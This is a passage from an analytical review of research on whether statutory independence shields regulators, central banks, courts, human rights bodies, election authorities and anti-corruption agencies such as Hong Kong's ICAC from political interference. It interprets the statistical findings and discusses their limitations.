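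Hanretty and Koop found that formal independence does matter for practical independence. They studied 87 agencies in 17 countries, in sectors ranging from telecoms to food safety. They used a multilevel regression, which estimates how practical independence changes with one factor while holding the others constant, and allows for similarities between agencies in the same country. The table shows the results from their simpler model. A typical difference is one standard deviation, a common measure of how much agencies or countries vary.

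| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Typical difference | Effect on practical independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 1.05 (0.34) | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Rule of law | 1.23 (0.19) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Number of veto players | 0.20 (0.06) | 1.40 | 0.28 |

A typically stronger statute raised practical independence by a little over a quarter of its standard deviation of 0.82. In an average agency, heads would serve about 5.9 years instead of 5.3, and vulnerability would fall from 9% to about 5%. The effect on turnover taken alone was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard.

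A typical difference in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and Britain, affected regulators' practical independence about twice as much as a typical difference in statutes did. Hanretty and Koop give the example of the Greek financial markets regulator, which would need both one of the strongest statutes in the sample and a rule of law as strong as Norway's to become as independent as Germany's BaFin.

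The studies conflict less than they seem to, because a strong statute might make independence more likely without guaranteeing it. Smoking, similarly, greatly raises the risk of lung cancer but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, since some non-smokers get the disease and most smokers do not.

Maggetti's sample was also too small to detect a modest effect. The correlation among his 16 regulators was about 0.23. If that were the true correlation, a study of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in seven.

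But among Hanretty and Koop's 87 agencies, the simple correlation between formal and practical independence was only 0.03, even weaker than in Maggetti's study, so sample size cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of the statute appeared only after they adjusted for the rule of law and veto players. One would expect this if legislatures write stronger laws where interference is more likely, as Gilardi's work suggests.

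The measures differ too. Maggetti looked at contacts and influence, while Hanretty and Koop looked at how long agency heads stayed in office. Both sets of results could be right, because a statute could easily protect a head's job without stopping a minister from influencing the agency's decisions.

Hanretty and Koop's result is somewhat fragile. When they counted departures within nine or 12 months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence narrowly missed significance even at the 10% level. The result held when they used Gilardi's original scores and when they limited the data to 1990–2010. With only 17 countries, it is also hard to separate the effects of national characteristics such as the rule of law and veto players.

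Courts play a part in both the statutory and the constituency explanation, so the strong effect of the rule of law does not settle the dispute between them. Hanretty and Koop's model also cannot show whether statutes work better where courts are stronger, because it estimates a single effect of formal independence for all countries.

### How politicians used their powers

Turnover data do not show why a regulator's head left. *Regulation after delegation* (Thatcher, 2002) looked more closely at how politicians treated the senior members of competition, utility, media and financial regulators in four countries from 1990 to 2001.

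| Members of regulators | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held or ran for public office | 1 of 33 | 4 of 46 | 2 of 13 | 13 of 41 |
| Had a publicly known party affiliation | 0 of 33 | 21 of 46 | 5 of 13 | 30 of 41 |
| Resigned before the end of their term | 5 of 33 | 6 of 46 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 41 |

Thatcher found no formal dismissals. Many of those who resigned early left for personal or professional reasons, such as a better job. Ministers also rarely reversed regulators' decisions. German economics ministers could allow a merger that the competition authority had refused, but they overturned only six of its decisions between 1973 and 2000. In Britain, ministers rejected the Office of Fair Trading's advice on whether to refer a merger for investigation in only 14 cases from 1990 to 1997.

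This restraint does not prove that the regulators were independent. Thatcher notes that any politicians who controlled these agencies must have used less visible means. One was funding, since the agencies had small budgets and staffs compared with the companies they regulated.

Politicians can also influence a regulator through appointments. In Italy, almost every member of the communications regulator had a clear party affiliation. A minister who has appointed an ally has little need to dismiss anyone, so members of a politicised agency may have long tenures and few open conflicts.

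*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, by the political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik, found that governments in Western Europe were more likely to appoint people with ties to a governing party when an agency had more formal independence. This makes sense from a minister's point of view, because choosing a sympathetic agency head matters more when the law makes it hard to influence that person after the appointment.

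Guarantees against dismissal may therefore shift political influence to appointments instead of removing it. Measures of turnover and vulnerability might not reveal this shift, and Hanretty and Koop's index leaves out the rules on who appoints the head. However, party ties do not prove that a regulator obeys the party. Giuliano Amato, who led Italy's competition authority from 1994 to 1997, had party links, and Thatcher notes that such people may also be experts. A party loyalist with a long, secure term may also still be in office when a rival party takes power, and so be independent of at least that government.

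### Do independent regulators get better results?

Even if statutes change behaviour, they may not improve results. Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, tested this for national competition authorities, which investigate cartels and abuses of market power. He scored their formal independence in 27 European Union countries from 1993 to 2009, giving 0 to countries that had no authority. An independent authority should reassure foreign investors that the government will not favour domestic firms, and should deter companies from fixing prices. Guidi therefore looked for higher foreign investment and lower consumer price inflation where authorities were more independent.

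He found no significant effect on either. Adjusting for economic and political differences between countries did not change this.

Guidi considered counting investigations and decisions instead, but authorities record them differently, and one ruling against a multinational may matter more than 20 against small firms. However, the measures he chose depend on far more than competition policy. A cement cartel might cost builders a lot of money without visibly affecting a country's consumer prices. None of the economic or political factors in Guidi's full model explained foreign investment either, so the model would probably have missed a modest effect of independence. Investors may also care more about how an authority behaves than about its statute, as Guidi suggests.

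So his study gives reason to doubt that formal independence brings large economy-wide benefits, but it provides little evidence on whether independent authorities catch more cartels. It does not contradict the more favourable finding in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, which concerns the quality of the authorities' own work.

Utilities allow a more direct test. *Regulatory Independence, Investment and Political Interference* (Cambini and Rondi, 2011) covers 80 publicly traded companies in energy, telecoms, water and transport across 15 EU countries from 1994 to 2004. If independent regulators make governments' promises to investors more credible, companies should invest more. Cambini and Rondi compared each company's yearly investment, as a share of its capital, with and without an independent regulator.

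Companies invested more when they had an independent regulator. Among companies that had one, those whose regulator scored higher on Gilardi's index invested more. This is some of the best evidence that formal independence has practical benefits.

Cause and effect could run the other way, since a government that wants new infrastructure may create an independent regulator as part of the same plan. Cambini and Rondi tried to address this by predicting where independent regulators would exist from country characteristics such as the electoral system and the legal protection of investors. The method works only if these characteristics do not affect utility investment in some other way. Most showed no separate effect when added to the model directly, which supports that assumption but does not prove it.

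The benefit also depended on who was in government. Cambini and Rondi placed governments on a scale from 0 for the extreme left to 10 for the extreme right, and their estimate of the regulator's effect on the investment rate was

effect = 0.082 − 0.013 × government's position

The effect was a gain of roughly 3.4 percentage points for the most left-wing government in the data, at about 3.7, and about 0.8 points at the average position of 5.7. It became negative above 6.3 and was a loss of about 2.2 points for the most right-wing government, at 8.0.

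Cambini and Rondi suggest that very conservative governments clashed with independent regulators, which made companies uncertain about future rules, but they did not observe any such clashes. The governments with negative estimates included those of Helmut Kohl in Germany and John Major in Britain, which were hardly extreme. Another possible explanation is that companies already trusted conservative governments to treat them well, so an independent regulator had less to add, but this would explain only a smaller benefit and not the negative estimates.

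Higher investment is also an incomplete measure of effectiveness. A regulator could encourage it by letting companies charge customers too much, and Cambini and Rondi did not test whether customers got better service or lower prices as a result.

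## Statistical studies of central banks, courts, human rights bodies and election authorities

Western Europe's regulators work under broadly similar governments and courts, so comparing them reveals little about what a statute achieves where courts are weak or rulers are hostile. Studies of central banks, highest courts, human rights bodies and election authorities cover much more of the world.

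### Central banks and inflation

A government that controls its central bank can make it lend money to cover a budget deficit, which pushes up prices. If legal independence limits this lending, countries whose laws give the central bank more independence should have lower inflation. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) tested this with data from up to 72 countries.

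Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored each central bank law from 0 to 1 in four periods between 1950 and 1989. Rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal make up 20% of the score, control over monetary policy 15%, the bank's stated objectives 15%, and limits on lending to the government 50%. The three authors also recorded how often the governor changed, a measure that Hanretty and Koop later used for regulators.

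A few countries had three-digit inflation, which would have dominated the results. Cukierman and colleagues therefore converted the inflation rate π into

D = π ÷ (1 + π)

which is the share of its value that money loses in a year. Inflation of 100% gives a D of 0.5. The table shows how much D changes when each measure rises by 1 and the other stays the same. A t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level.

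| Measure | Industrial countries (t-statistic) | Developing countries (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | −0.06 (−2.54) | 0.01 (0.11) |
| Turnover of governors | −0.08 (−1.81) | 0.28 (4.80) |
| Observations (one country in one period) | 79 | 135 |

Industrial countries whose laws gave central banks more independence tended to have lower inflation. West Germany's law scored highest in the 1980s, at 0.69, and Belgium's and Norway's scored lowest, at 0.17. The estimate implies that inflation would be three or four percentage points a year lower under West Germany's law than under Belgium's.

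In developing countries, inflation was strongly related to how often central bank governors were replaced but not to the bank's legal independence. For the 1980s, the equation implies inflation of about 20% where governors stayed for five years on average and about 34% where they stayed for two.

The median legal score was almost the same in both groups, so weaker laws in developing countries cannot explain the difference. Developing countries seem to have departed further from their laws. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Across the whole sample, differences in the legal term explained no more than 7% of the variation in turnover. Cukierman and colleagues also found no sign that the law worked better in developing countries where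 governors kept their jobs longer.

Even in industrial countries, the effect came from the legal limits on lending to the government. These limits predicted low inflation about as well as the whole index, while the rules on the governor, monetary policy and objectives added nothing significant. A lending limit forbids a specific act, and anyone who can read the bank's accounts can spot a breach. Protecting the governor's job still lets ministers ask for loans in private.

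This only partly supports the statutory explanation. A lending limit restricts the bank as well as the government, so it could keep inflation down even if the governor obeyed the finance minister in everything else.

### Later evidence on central banks

Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined the results of 59 studies statistically in a meta-analysis. They found publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are published more often than those that do not, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation. In another version of the paper, the link was significant in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but it depended on the index and the period.

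Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, collected 282 estimates and found that central bank independence was associated with lower inflation both in former communist countries and elsewhere. SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023) describes an almost perfect correlation between the two in advanced economies from 1955 to 1988, but concludes that researchers struggle to find a significant effect across all groups of countries and all periods.

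More recent estimates for developing countries contradict the 1992 result. They suggest that strengthening a central bank's legal independence lowers inflation by an average of 1 to 6 percentage points in most of these countries. The effect is larger in democracies but also appears in autocracies, and every part of the legal index contributes to it, not only the lending limits.

Timing complicates all of this later work. Romelli notes in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* that central bank laws have generally moved towards more independence over the past five decades. Inflation also fell in much of the world for part of that time, so researchers have to separate the effect of a country's reform from a decline that might have happened anyway.

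There is some evidence that law and outside support complement each other. In a 2003 study, Philip Keefer and David Stasavage found that legal independence reduced inflation more in countries with more veto players (cited in Voigt, Gutmann and Feld, 2014, *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On*).

### Reverse causation and selection

Inflation can weaken a central bank as well as result from its weakness. People partly blame the bank for rising prices, which reduces its authority when it disagrees with the finance ministry. Cukierman and colleagues tested for this by predicting the figures for each period, roughly a decade, from those for the period before:

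D = 0.02 + 0.79 × previous D + 0.17 × previous turnover

turnover = 0.09 + 0.54 × previous D + 0.43 × previous turnover

Suppose two countries have the same turnover, but D is 0.5 in one and 0.1 in the other. The second equation predicts that turnover a decade later will be about 0.22 higher in the country with higher inflation, roughly the difference between governors who last five years and governors who last less than two and a half. The first equation then predicts that this extra turnover will add about 0.04 to D in the following decade. Cukierman and colleagues call this feedback between inflation and turnover a vicious circle.

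They tried to isolate the effect of governors' turnover on inflation by using only the part of turnover predicted by other data, including the previous decade's inflation. The effect remained strong. But this method works only if past inflation affects present inflation solely through turnover, and the first equation shows that high inflation also tends to persist by itself.

Laws change too rarely for a burst of inflation to explain most of them. A different objection is that governments already willing to leave a central bank alone may also be the most willing to legislate its independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* gives a version of this objection, in which a country's desire for stability leads it to create an independent central bank. Japan had low inflation, averaging about 3% in the 1980s, although its central bank law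 scored only 0.18 for independence. Cukierman and colleagues point out that the finance ministry, which strongly influenced the bank, was unusually hostile to inflation.

A study that does not account for governments' willingness to respect independence will misjudge the law. In a simple linear model,

estimated effect of the law = true effect + *a* × *b*

where *a* is how much a government's willingness adds to a body's independence, and *b* is how much more willing governments with strong laws are than governments with weak ones. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and *a* is 0.5.

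| Who passes strong laws? | *b* | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly governments that would respect independence anyway | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Willing and unwilling governments equally | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mainly governments that would otherwise interfere | −0.4 | 0 |

The same law could therefore appear twice as effective as it is, or appear to have no effect. The central bank results for industrial countries may overstate the law's effect for the reason given in the first row. Research on courts suggests that the last row is also realistic.

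### Courts and economic growth

Independent courts, like independent regulators, can reassure investors, because a company that trusts the judges has less need to trust the ministers. Feld and Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, found that the practical independence of judges raised growth in income per person across 57 countries, while their legal independence had no effect.

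Both measures, described by Hayo and Voigt (2003) in *Explaining de facto judicial independence*, cover only a country's highest court, since it can overrule the others. The legal score averages 12 items, such as who appoints the judges, how long their terms are and whether the law protects their pay. The practical score averages eight, including how long judges actually serve, how often governments have removed them since 1960, whether their pay has kept up with prices, and how often other branches of government failed to act when a ruling required it.

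The correlation between the two scores was 0.22 across 80 countries, almost the same as among Maggetti's 16 regulators. With 80 countries, a correlation of this size is just about statistically significant, but the law accounts for only about 5% of the differences in practice. Voigt and colleagues report that weak correlations are usual where researchers score both kinds of independence. Competition agencies are an exception, as law and practice diverge little.

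Hayo and Voigt suggest that politicians write constitutions partly to impress voters, foreign investors and aid donors, and that Western consultants recommend independent courts to poorer countries. A government may therefore gain from strong guarantees of judicial independence that it does not intend to honour. The guarantees become a disadvantage only later, when a court rules against the government and it must decide whether to obey.

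They then tested a long list of other possible influences and discarded those that explained little. Five remained. Judges were more independent in practice where

- the law gave them more independence
- people had more confidence in the legal system
- incomes were higher
- politics was less stable
- the system was parliamentary instead of presidential.

The law still had some effect when Hayo and Voigt adjusted for the other factors. The result for public confidence fits the constituency explanation, although people may trust courts because the courts are independent. Press freedom and the number of veto players were on the original list of factors but not among the final five, which counts somewhat against that explanation. But richer countries tend to have freer media, so the estimated effect of income may include some of the effect of press freedom.

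The result for instability fits the theory that politicians who may soon lose power have reason to protect the courts.

Voigt and colleagues repeated the growth study using growth data for up to 104 countries from 1990 to 2008. Growth was again strongly related to practical independence but not to legal independence. Countries where practical independence had improved also grew faster. The benefit was greater in countries with more democratic institutions and stronger checks and balances.

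Some of this correlation may come from growth causing independence. A growing economy makes it easier for a government to maintain judges' pay and the court's budget, and both count towards the practical score. A long slump could lower the score even if no politician pressured a judge. Looking at improvements within countries removes the influence of permanent features such as legal tradition, but it does not rule out this effect of growth on the score.

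Independent courts may also protect other bodies. Voigt and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Hayo and Voigt in which greater practical independence for judges appeared to lead to greater practical independence for central banks. But some governments may simply be less inclined to interfere with either.

### Rules on selecting and removing judges

An overall score for legal independence can hide the effect of particular rules. *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* lists studies that found anything from a weak positive to a weak negative link between judicial independence in law and in practice. Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, argue that legal protections work in combination. In their study, only rules on selecting and removing judges made judges more independent in practice, and only when a country had both.

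The invented courts below show why this matters for measurement. Each rule has a score from 0 to 1. Averaging the scores counts each rule separately, while multiplying them gives a high result only if both rules are strong.

| Invented court | Selection | Removal | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government picks the judges but can hardly remove them | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Moderate protection on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
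| Strong protection on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The first two courts have the same average, but the government can control the first through appointments. Hanretty and Koop's index leaves out appointment rules, which are half of the most useful combination if regulators resemble courts in this respect.

The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions could check the executive. The rules may matter less in democracies because elections and opposition parties already discourage attacks on judges. The result for checks on the executive suggests that rules work better when someone else can object to a breach.

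Selection remains a concern because an authoritarian ruler who agrees to share the power to appoint and give up the power to dismiss may already have been weaker or more tolerant than other rulers. Researchers who examine many combinations of rules may also find one that appears to work only by chance.

In contrast, Cukierman and colleagues found that rules on appointing and dismissing a central bank's governor did not matter for inflation once they accounted for lending limits. However, they averaged those rules, so they could have missed an effect that depends on having both appointment and dismissal rules. Inflation is also further removed from the law than judges' behaviour is.

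### Human rights institutions

National human rights institutions are public bodies, such as commissions and ombudsmen, that monitor how the state treats people. Many investigate complaints against the police, prisons and ministries, which gives governments reason to resent them. The United Nations has promoted them since 1993, and almost 120 countries had them by 2017.

In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*, Linos and Pegram (2017) used statistics and case studies and found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to these institutions' effectiveness, even in authoritarian regimes and countries in transition. The pattern was similar when they used a different cutoff for democracy.

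This is the best evidence for the statutory explanation among the studies of these four kinds of body. If the constituency explanation were complete, a statute should have little effect under a hostile government, where courts and media also tend to be weak. The finding also concerns effectiveness, not only independent behaviour.

The way human rights institutions spread makes the finding more credible. Many governments followed a UN template, the Paris Principles. A network of these institutions reviews its members against the template and gives the best of them "A" status, which lets them speak at the UN Human Rights Council. A government that copies the template to improve its reputation abroad may end up with a stronger law than it would have written for itself, so a strong law is less reliable evidence that the government is willing to respect independence.

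The template only partly solves the problem, because governments still decide how closely to follow it. The network has downgraded institutions in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Thailand and Venezuela, but its reviews are also imperfect. Linos and Pegram cite a complaint by the human rights group Alkarama that Qatar's committee kept its "A" status in 2016 although it was not independent of the executive.

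Linos and Pegram found that the power to handle complaints is particularly useful because it helps an institution build broad support. Prisoners and pensioners, for example, have a personal reason to defend an ombudsman that has resolved their cases. Peru's ombudsman, whose founding statute dates from 1995 under the authoritarian president Alberto Fujimori, handled 16,478 cases in 1997 and 130,616 in 2016. The Universal Rights Group's *Twenty-five years later, how much do national human rights institutions matter?* attributes the increase to the office having proved its worth by resolving many complaints and using them to identify wider abuses.

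A larger caseload does not prove that an institution is effective, since it could also result from more abuse or more local offices. The Universal Rights Group cautions that the finding on complaints is not straightforward.

This evidence supports both explanations, because the legal power comes first but works by creating supporters. In the auditor illustration, a statute that makes a body useful to thousands of people may over time raise *s*, the chance that someone is ready to punish interference. Legislators may therefore be able to give a new body supporters, as well as protection for its head.

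Neither kind of legal provision guarantees funding. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission had its workforce cut by half, according to a 2012 newspaper report that Linos and Pegram cite.

### Election authorities

A government can lose power because of an election authority's work, so the temptation to interfere is unusually strong. In *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?*, James, Loeber and colleagues (2019) compared authorities around the world. Elections had significantly higher integrity where the authority could operate independently of the government. But this practical independence was only weakly related to the authority's institutional design.

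International IDEA's *Independence in Electoral Management* similarly concludes that making an election authority legally separate is not enough to prevent political interference.

In *Building Better Electoral Management?*, Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett review earlier studies of whether legally separating election authorities from the government improves elections. Studies within Latin America and Africa found better elections where authorities were independent of the government, while global studies found a very weak or even negative link. Van Ham and Garnett suspect that a lack of detailed data on institutional design caused much of the disagreement.

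Selection could produce the same conflict. In some old democracies, such as Denmark, a government ministry organises national elections and voters trust the results. Countries with a history of rigged elections have more reason to create a separate commission. The invented figures below rate elections in 20 countries from 0 to 100.

| | Ministry runs elections | Independent commission runs elections |
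|---|---|---|
| Old democracies | 8 countries, average 80 | 2 countries, average 85 |
| New democracies | 2 countries, average 50 | 8 countries, average 60 |
| All countries | Average 74 | Average 65 |

Commissions do better within each group but worse overall, because most of them are in countries where elections are harder to run well. A study of new democracies alone would find a benefit of 10 points, and a global study that ignored the countries' histories would find a loss of nine.

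The link between practical independence and good elections may also not be causal. A government that intends to compete fairly has no need to interfere with the election authority, so its restraint could explain both the authority's independence and the quality of the election. James and colleagues' study cannot easily distinguish this possibility from an effect of independence itself.

Election authorities also need more than independence. James and colleagues recommend more resources and better working conditions for staff. More than 500 officials reportedly died while running Indonesia's elections in April 2019, and election violence was not the cause.

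### Which legal rules predict what

The table sets out the main results for legal rules alone, leaving out measures of practical independence such as turnover.

| Body | Legal rules | What they predict | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks in industrial countries | Limits on lending to the government | Lower inflation | Countries that dislike inflation may be more likely to pass such laws |
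| Central banks in developing countries | Overall legal index | Nothing in the 1992 study; lower inflation in more recent estimates | Inflation fell in many countries while laws were becoming stronger |
| Highest courts | Overall legal index | Slightly more practical independence; no difference in growth | Some governments write strong guarantees for show |
| Highest courts | Selection and removal rules together | More practical independence, especially in authoritarian regimes and where others can check the executive | Rulers who accept both rules may be weaker or more tolerant |
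| Human rights institutions | Formal safeguards, especially with complaint-handling powers | Greater effectiveness, even in authoritarian regimes | Governments choose how closely to follow the UN template |
| Election authorities | Legal separation from the government | Better elections in Latin America and Africa; little or no benefit in global studies | Countries with trusted governments have less need of a separate authority |

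## Studies of public support: Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission and constitutional courts

Cross-national studies rarely measure how much the public supports a particular oversight body. Most use substitutes such as press freedom or confidence in the legal system as a whole. Researchers can look more closely at support for Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC), because they can compare nearly three decades of yearly opinion surveys with its case numbers. The ICAC has also worked under very different governments, since Britain handed Hong Kong to China in 1997 and Beijing sharply tightened its control in 2020.

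### The ICAC's legal position

The colonial government created the ICAC in 1974 after a corruption scandal. The police had handled corruption cases until then, and many people considered the police corrupt.

The law protects the ICAC from most of the Hong Kong government but not from the head of that government, the Chief Executive. Article 57 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, guarantees the ICAC's independence. The ICAC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) attributes this independence to the Commissioner being directly responsible to the Chief Executive. The Commissioner takes orders from nobody else. The Chief Executive nominates the Commissioner, and Beijing makes the appointment. The ICAC also cannot prosecute anyone, since that decision belongs to the Secretary for Justice, another member of the executive.

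The law requires the ICAC to build its own base of public support, since one of the Commissioner's statutory duties is "to enlist and foster public support in combatting corruption". The ICAC has a community relations department and a television drama series, *ICAC Investigators*.

The ICAC has shown that it is willing to confront the elite. In 2012 it arrested Rafael Hui, a former Chief Secretary, who was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison. In 2015 prosecutors charged Donald Tsang, a former Chief Executive, who was convicted but won on appeal. However, both men had already left office when they were arrested or charged.

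### Investigations and public support

Xu and Xu wanted to test their idea that an anti-corruption agency is safer when the public distrusts the rest of the government. They collected the ICAC's yearly figures on complaints, investigations, prosecutions and convictions from 1974 to 2019, and the ICAC's own surveys of about 1,500 people a year from 1992 to 2019.

Support for the ICAC counted as high in years when an above-median share of respondents said it deserved their support. The measure of the government's popularity combined satisfaction with the government, trust in it, and two questions about the Chief Executive, and the years were again divided at the median.

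| Government | Support for the ICAC | Average investigations a year | Share of complaints investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular | High | 3,775 | 91% |
| Unpopular | Low | 2,069 | 71% |
| Popular | High | 2,802 | 83% |
| Popular | Low | 2,718 | 81% |

Under unpopular governments, the ICAC carried out 82% more investigations a year when it had high public support, a statistically significant difference. Under popular governments, the ICAC's public support made almost no difference to the number of investigations. This fits Xu and Xu's theory, because a government the public distrusts would find it politically damaging to obstruct an agency the public trusts.

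The comparison rests on very few years, about six of high support and eight of low support, which is the only split consistent with the averages for the separate groups and for the whole sample. Xu and Xu say the sample is too small for a year-by-year regression to be informative, and they use simple tests of averages instead.

The number of complaints also explains half of the gap. Dividing investigations by the share of complaints investigated gives roughly 4,170 complaints a year in the first row and 2,930 in the second. If the ICAC had investigated 71% of complaints in both groups of years, the extra complaints alone would have raised investigations from 2,069 to about 2,950. The other half comes from the larger share of complaints that the ICAC investigated, but the difference in that share was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.074).

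Greater public confidence can raise both support in surveys and the number of complaints without making anyone in government more restrained. In 2013, for example, a scandal broke over Timothy Tong, a former Commissioner accused of spending public money on entertaining mainland Chinese officials. Xu and Xu attribute the subsequent fall in complaints and investigations to shaken confidence in the ICAC.

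A long decline in cases could produce a similar pattern. The ICAC received 4,371 corruption reports in 2002 (*Public Order*, a chapter of an official yearbook) and 2,297 complaints in 2019 (ICAC 2020). If most of the years with an unpopular government and low support came late in the period, the ICAC would have had fewer cases in those years anyway. The two figures are not fully comparable, because from 2011 the ICAC counted each complaint separately, whereas one earlier report might contain several (Legislative Council Secretariat 2020).

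Investigations are also a poor measure of practical independence. An agency can open thousands of cases against small contractors and none against the Chief Executive's friends. About 70% of the complaints that the ICAC could pursue between 2011 and 2019 concerned the private sector. Prosecutions are a slightly better measure, because they need the approval of a member of the government. Under unpopular governments, 13.6% of investigations led to prosecution when support for the ICAC was high and 12.0% when it was low, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

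### Who reports corruption, and who wants limits on the ICAC

The surveys are more informative about individuals, because Xu and Xu could analyse tens of thousands of answers. Respondents rated the ICAC's effectiveness on a five-point scale. Each extra point raised the chance that they would report corruption by 6.5 percentage points among those who thought corruption was widespread in government departments, and by 2.7 points among the rest.

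However, distrust of the government did not increase support for the ICAC overall. The table gives the predicted share of people in 1997 who would report corruption.

| Rating of the ICAC | Sees corruption in most departments | Sees no corruption in government |
|---|---|---|
| Very effective | 77% | 77% |
| Average | 64% | 74% |
| Very ineffective | 50% | 71% |

People who distrusted the government were never more willing to report corruption than people who trusted it. When the agency had a good reputation, distrust of the government only stopped making people less willing to report. This would still be a considerable achievement for an agency in a corrupt country, but it would not mean that the agency gained strength from the government's unpopularity.

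Xu and Xu also looked at whether people wanted to limit the ICAC's power. From 1994 to 2009, the surveys asked whether its powers were too large and whether it needed more outside supervision. The estimates support a narrower conclusion than Xu and Xu's claim that people who distrusted the government would tolerate abuses of power. In a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of an answer, the difference between people who saw widespread corruption in government and people who did not was

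difference in log-odds of wanting limits = 0.772 − 0.180 × rating of the ICAC

With a rating of 3, the difference is 0.23, so people who distrusted the government were more likely to want limits on the ICAC. The difference falls to 0.05 with a rating of 4 and becomes negative, at −0.13, only with the top rating of 5. Tolerance of unchecked power was therefore confined to people who distrusted the government and also thought the ICAC very effective.

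This pattern emerged after the 1997 handover. When the government proposed a national security law in 2002 and 2003, critics feared that it might use the ICAC for political policing. People who trusted the government and considered the ICAC effective became more likely to want limits on it, perhaps because they saw less need for such a powerful agency.

### What it means to say the ICAC deserves support

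Xu and Xu stress that support for the ICAC was much more stable than support for Hong Kong's chief justices. But almost everyone says that an anti-corruption agency deserves support, so the answers have little room to vary. Although an outside firm conducts the interviews, some people may also hesitate to criticise a law enforcement agency in a survey it commissioned.

An independent poll gave a very different impression in 2016. That July, Commissioner Simon Peh removed Rebecca Li as acting head of operations, the ICAC's top investigative post. The ICAC was then investigating the Chief Executive, Leung Chun-ying, over undeclared payments from a company. Peh said the decision was his own, and Leung denied any part in it.

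HKU POP (2016), the University of Hong Kong's polling programme, found that satisfaction with the ICAC fell from 66% in May to 50% in November. Its net rating was the lowest of the nine forces in the poll, below the police, who had usually come last. Yet in the ICAC's own survey for the same year, 96.2% of respondents said that the commission deserved their support (ICAC, *Graft situation remains stable despite slight rise in complaints*, 2017).

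Both figures may be accurate. Researchers who study courts distinguish specific support, which is approval of what an institution has recently done, from diffuse support, which is a wish to keep the institution even when its decisions are unwelcome. The ICAC's question comes closer to measuring diffuse support, and the university's to measuring specific support. The public may therefore still have wanted an anti-corruption agency but doubted that this one was working properly.

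Public displeasure had no obvious effect on the outcome. The ICAC's advisory committee on corruption, whose members the Chief Executive appoints, described the change as a normal personnel matter. Li left the ICAC, and the investigation of Leung ended in 2018 without charges. These events do not prove that anyone interfered, since the evidence may have been weak. But public support did not protect the official in charge of investigations in the clearest conflict between the ICAC's work and the one person with legal authority over it.

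### The ICAC since 2020

Xu and Xu's data end in 2019, when the government's popularity was at a record low and a record 81% of respondents said they would report corruption to the ICAC. They cite a 2020 survey by Xiao, Scott and Gong in which 47% of respondents said the government's handling of the 2019 protests had greatly changed their view of the government, while only 16% said it had greatly changed their view of the ICAC. At that point, trust in the ICAC was much higher than trust in the government, a gap that is supposed to protect the agency.

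Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020. In 2021 it introduced vetting for all candidates for the legislature and cut the number of directly elected seats to 20 out of 90. Calling on people to boycott an election or spoil their ballots also became a crime, and the ICAC enforces this ban. Around the December 2025 election, the ICAC had arrested 11 people under the ban and prosecutors had charged three of them, The Standard reported. The ICAC stationed more than 1,300 officers at polling stations and regional offices on election day.

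The ICAC's description of its own role has changed too. Its staff training now covers national security, as ICAC advisers noted with approval in their reports for 2025. In its latest annual report, presented in ICAC (2026), Commissioner Woo Ying-ming promised to support the Chief Executive in "improving the executive-led system". An oversight body that values its independence from the executive would not normally promise this.

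However, the measures used in Xu and Xu's study show little deterioration. The ICAC's cases led to the prosecution of 175 people in 2025, compared with 197 in 2016. In the commission's 2024 survey, 93.1% of respondents said it deserved support, according to a release carried by PR Newswire.

The ICAC also still responds to public concern. In November 2025 a fire at Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate under renovation, raised suspicions of corruption in the building trade, and the ICAC set up a task force the next day. The Standard's *Corruption complaints spike by 40pc as building management cases surge* (2026) reports that the ICAC received 1,530 complaints in the first eight months of 2026, up 40% on the same period of 2025. The ICAC doubled the number of investigators on building cases to nearly 100. In June 2026 it charged seven people and two companies over the estate's renovation.

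An agency can therefore be active, popular and quick to answer complaints while openly aligning itself with the government. People in Hong Kong may value the ICAC as much as before, but they now have far fewer ways to punish anyone who interferes with it. The statute did not prevent this alignment either, because the Commissioner has always answered to the Chief Executive.

### Latvia and Lithuania

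Xu and Xu compare two other agencies modelled on the ICAC. Latvia's bureau publicised its work, and by 2009 it was among the country's most trusted public institutions. When the prime minister tried to remove its director, Aleksejs Loskutovs, the public and independent media defended him. Lithuania's service had good technical resources but a reputation for secrecy. When it raided the offices of powerful politicians shortly before the 2004 elections, the politicians retaliated and few people defended the service. Its director resigned under pressure.

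Latvia's bureau was more vulnerable when the economy was booming and the government was popular. It gained strength after the 2008 financial crisis turned voters against the political elite. The Latvian case fits Xu and Xu's argument better than much of their Hong Kong data does, because the conflict in Latvia was over an open attempt at interference.

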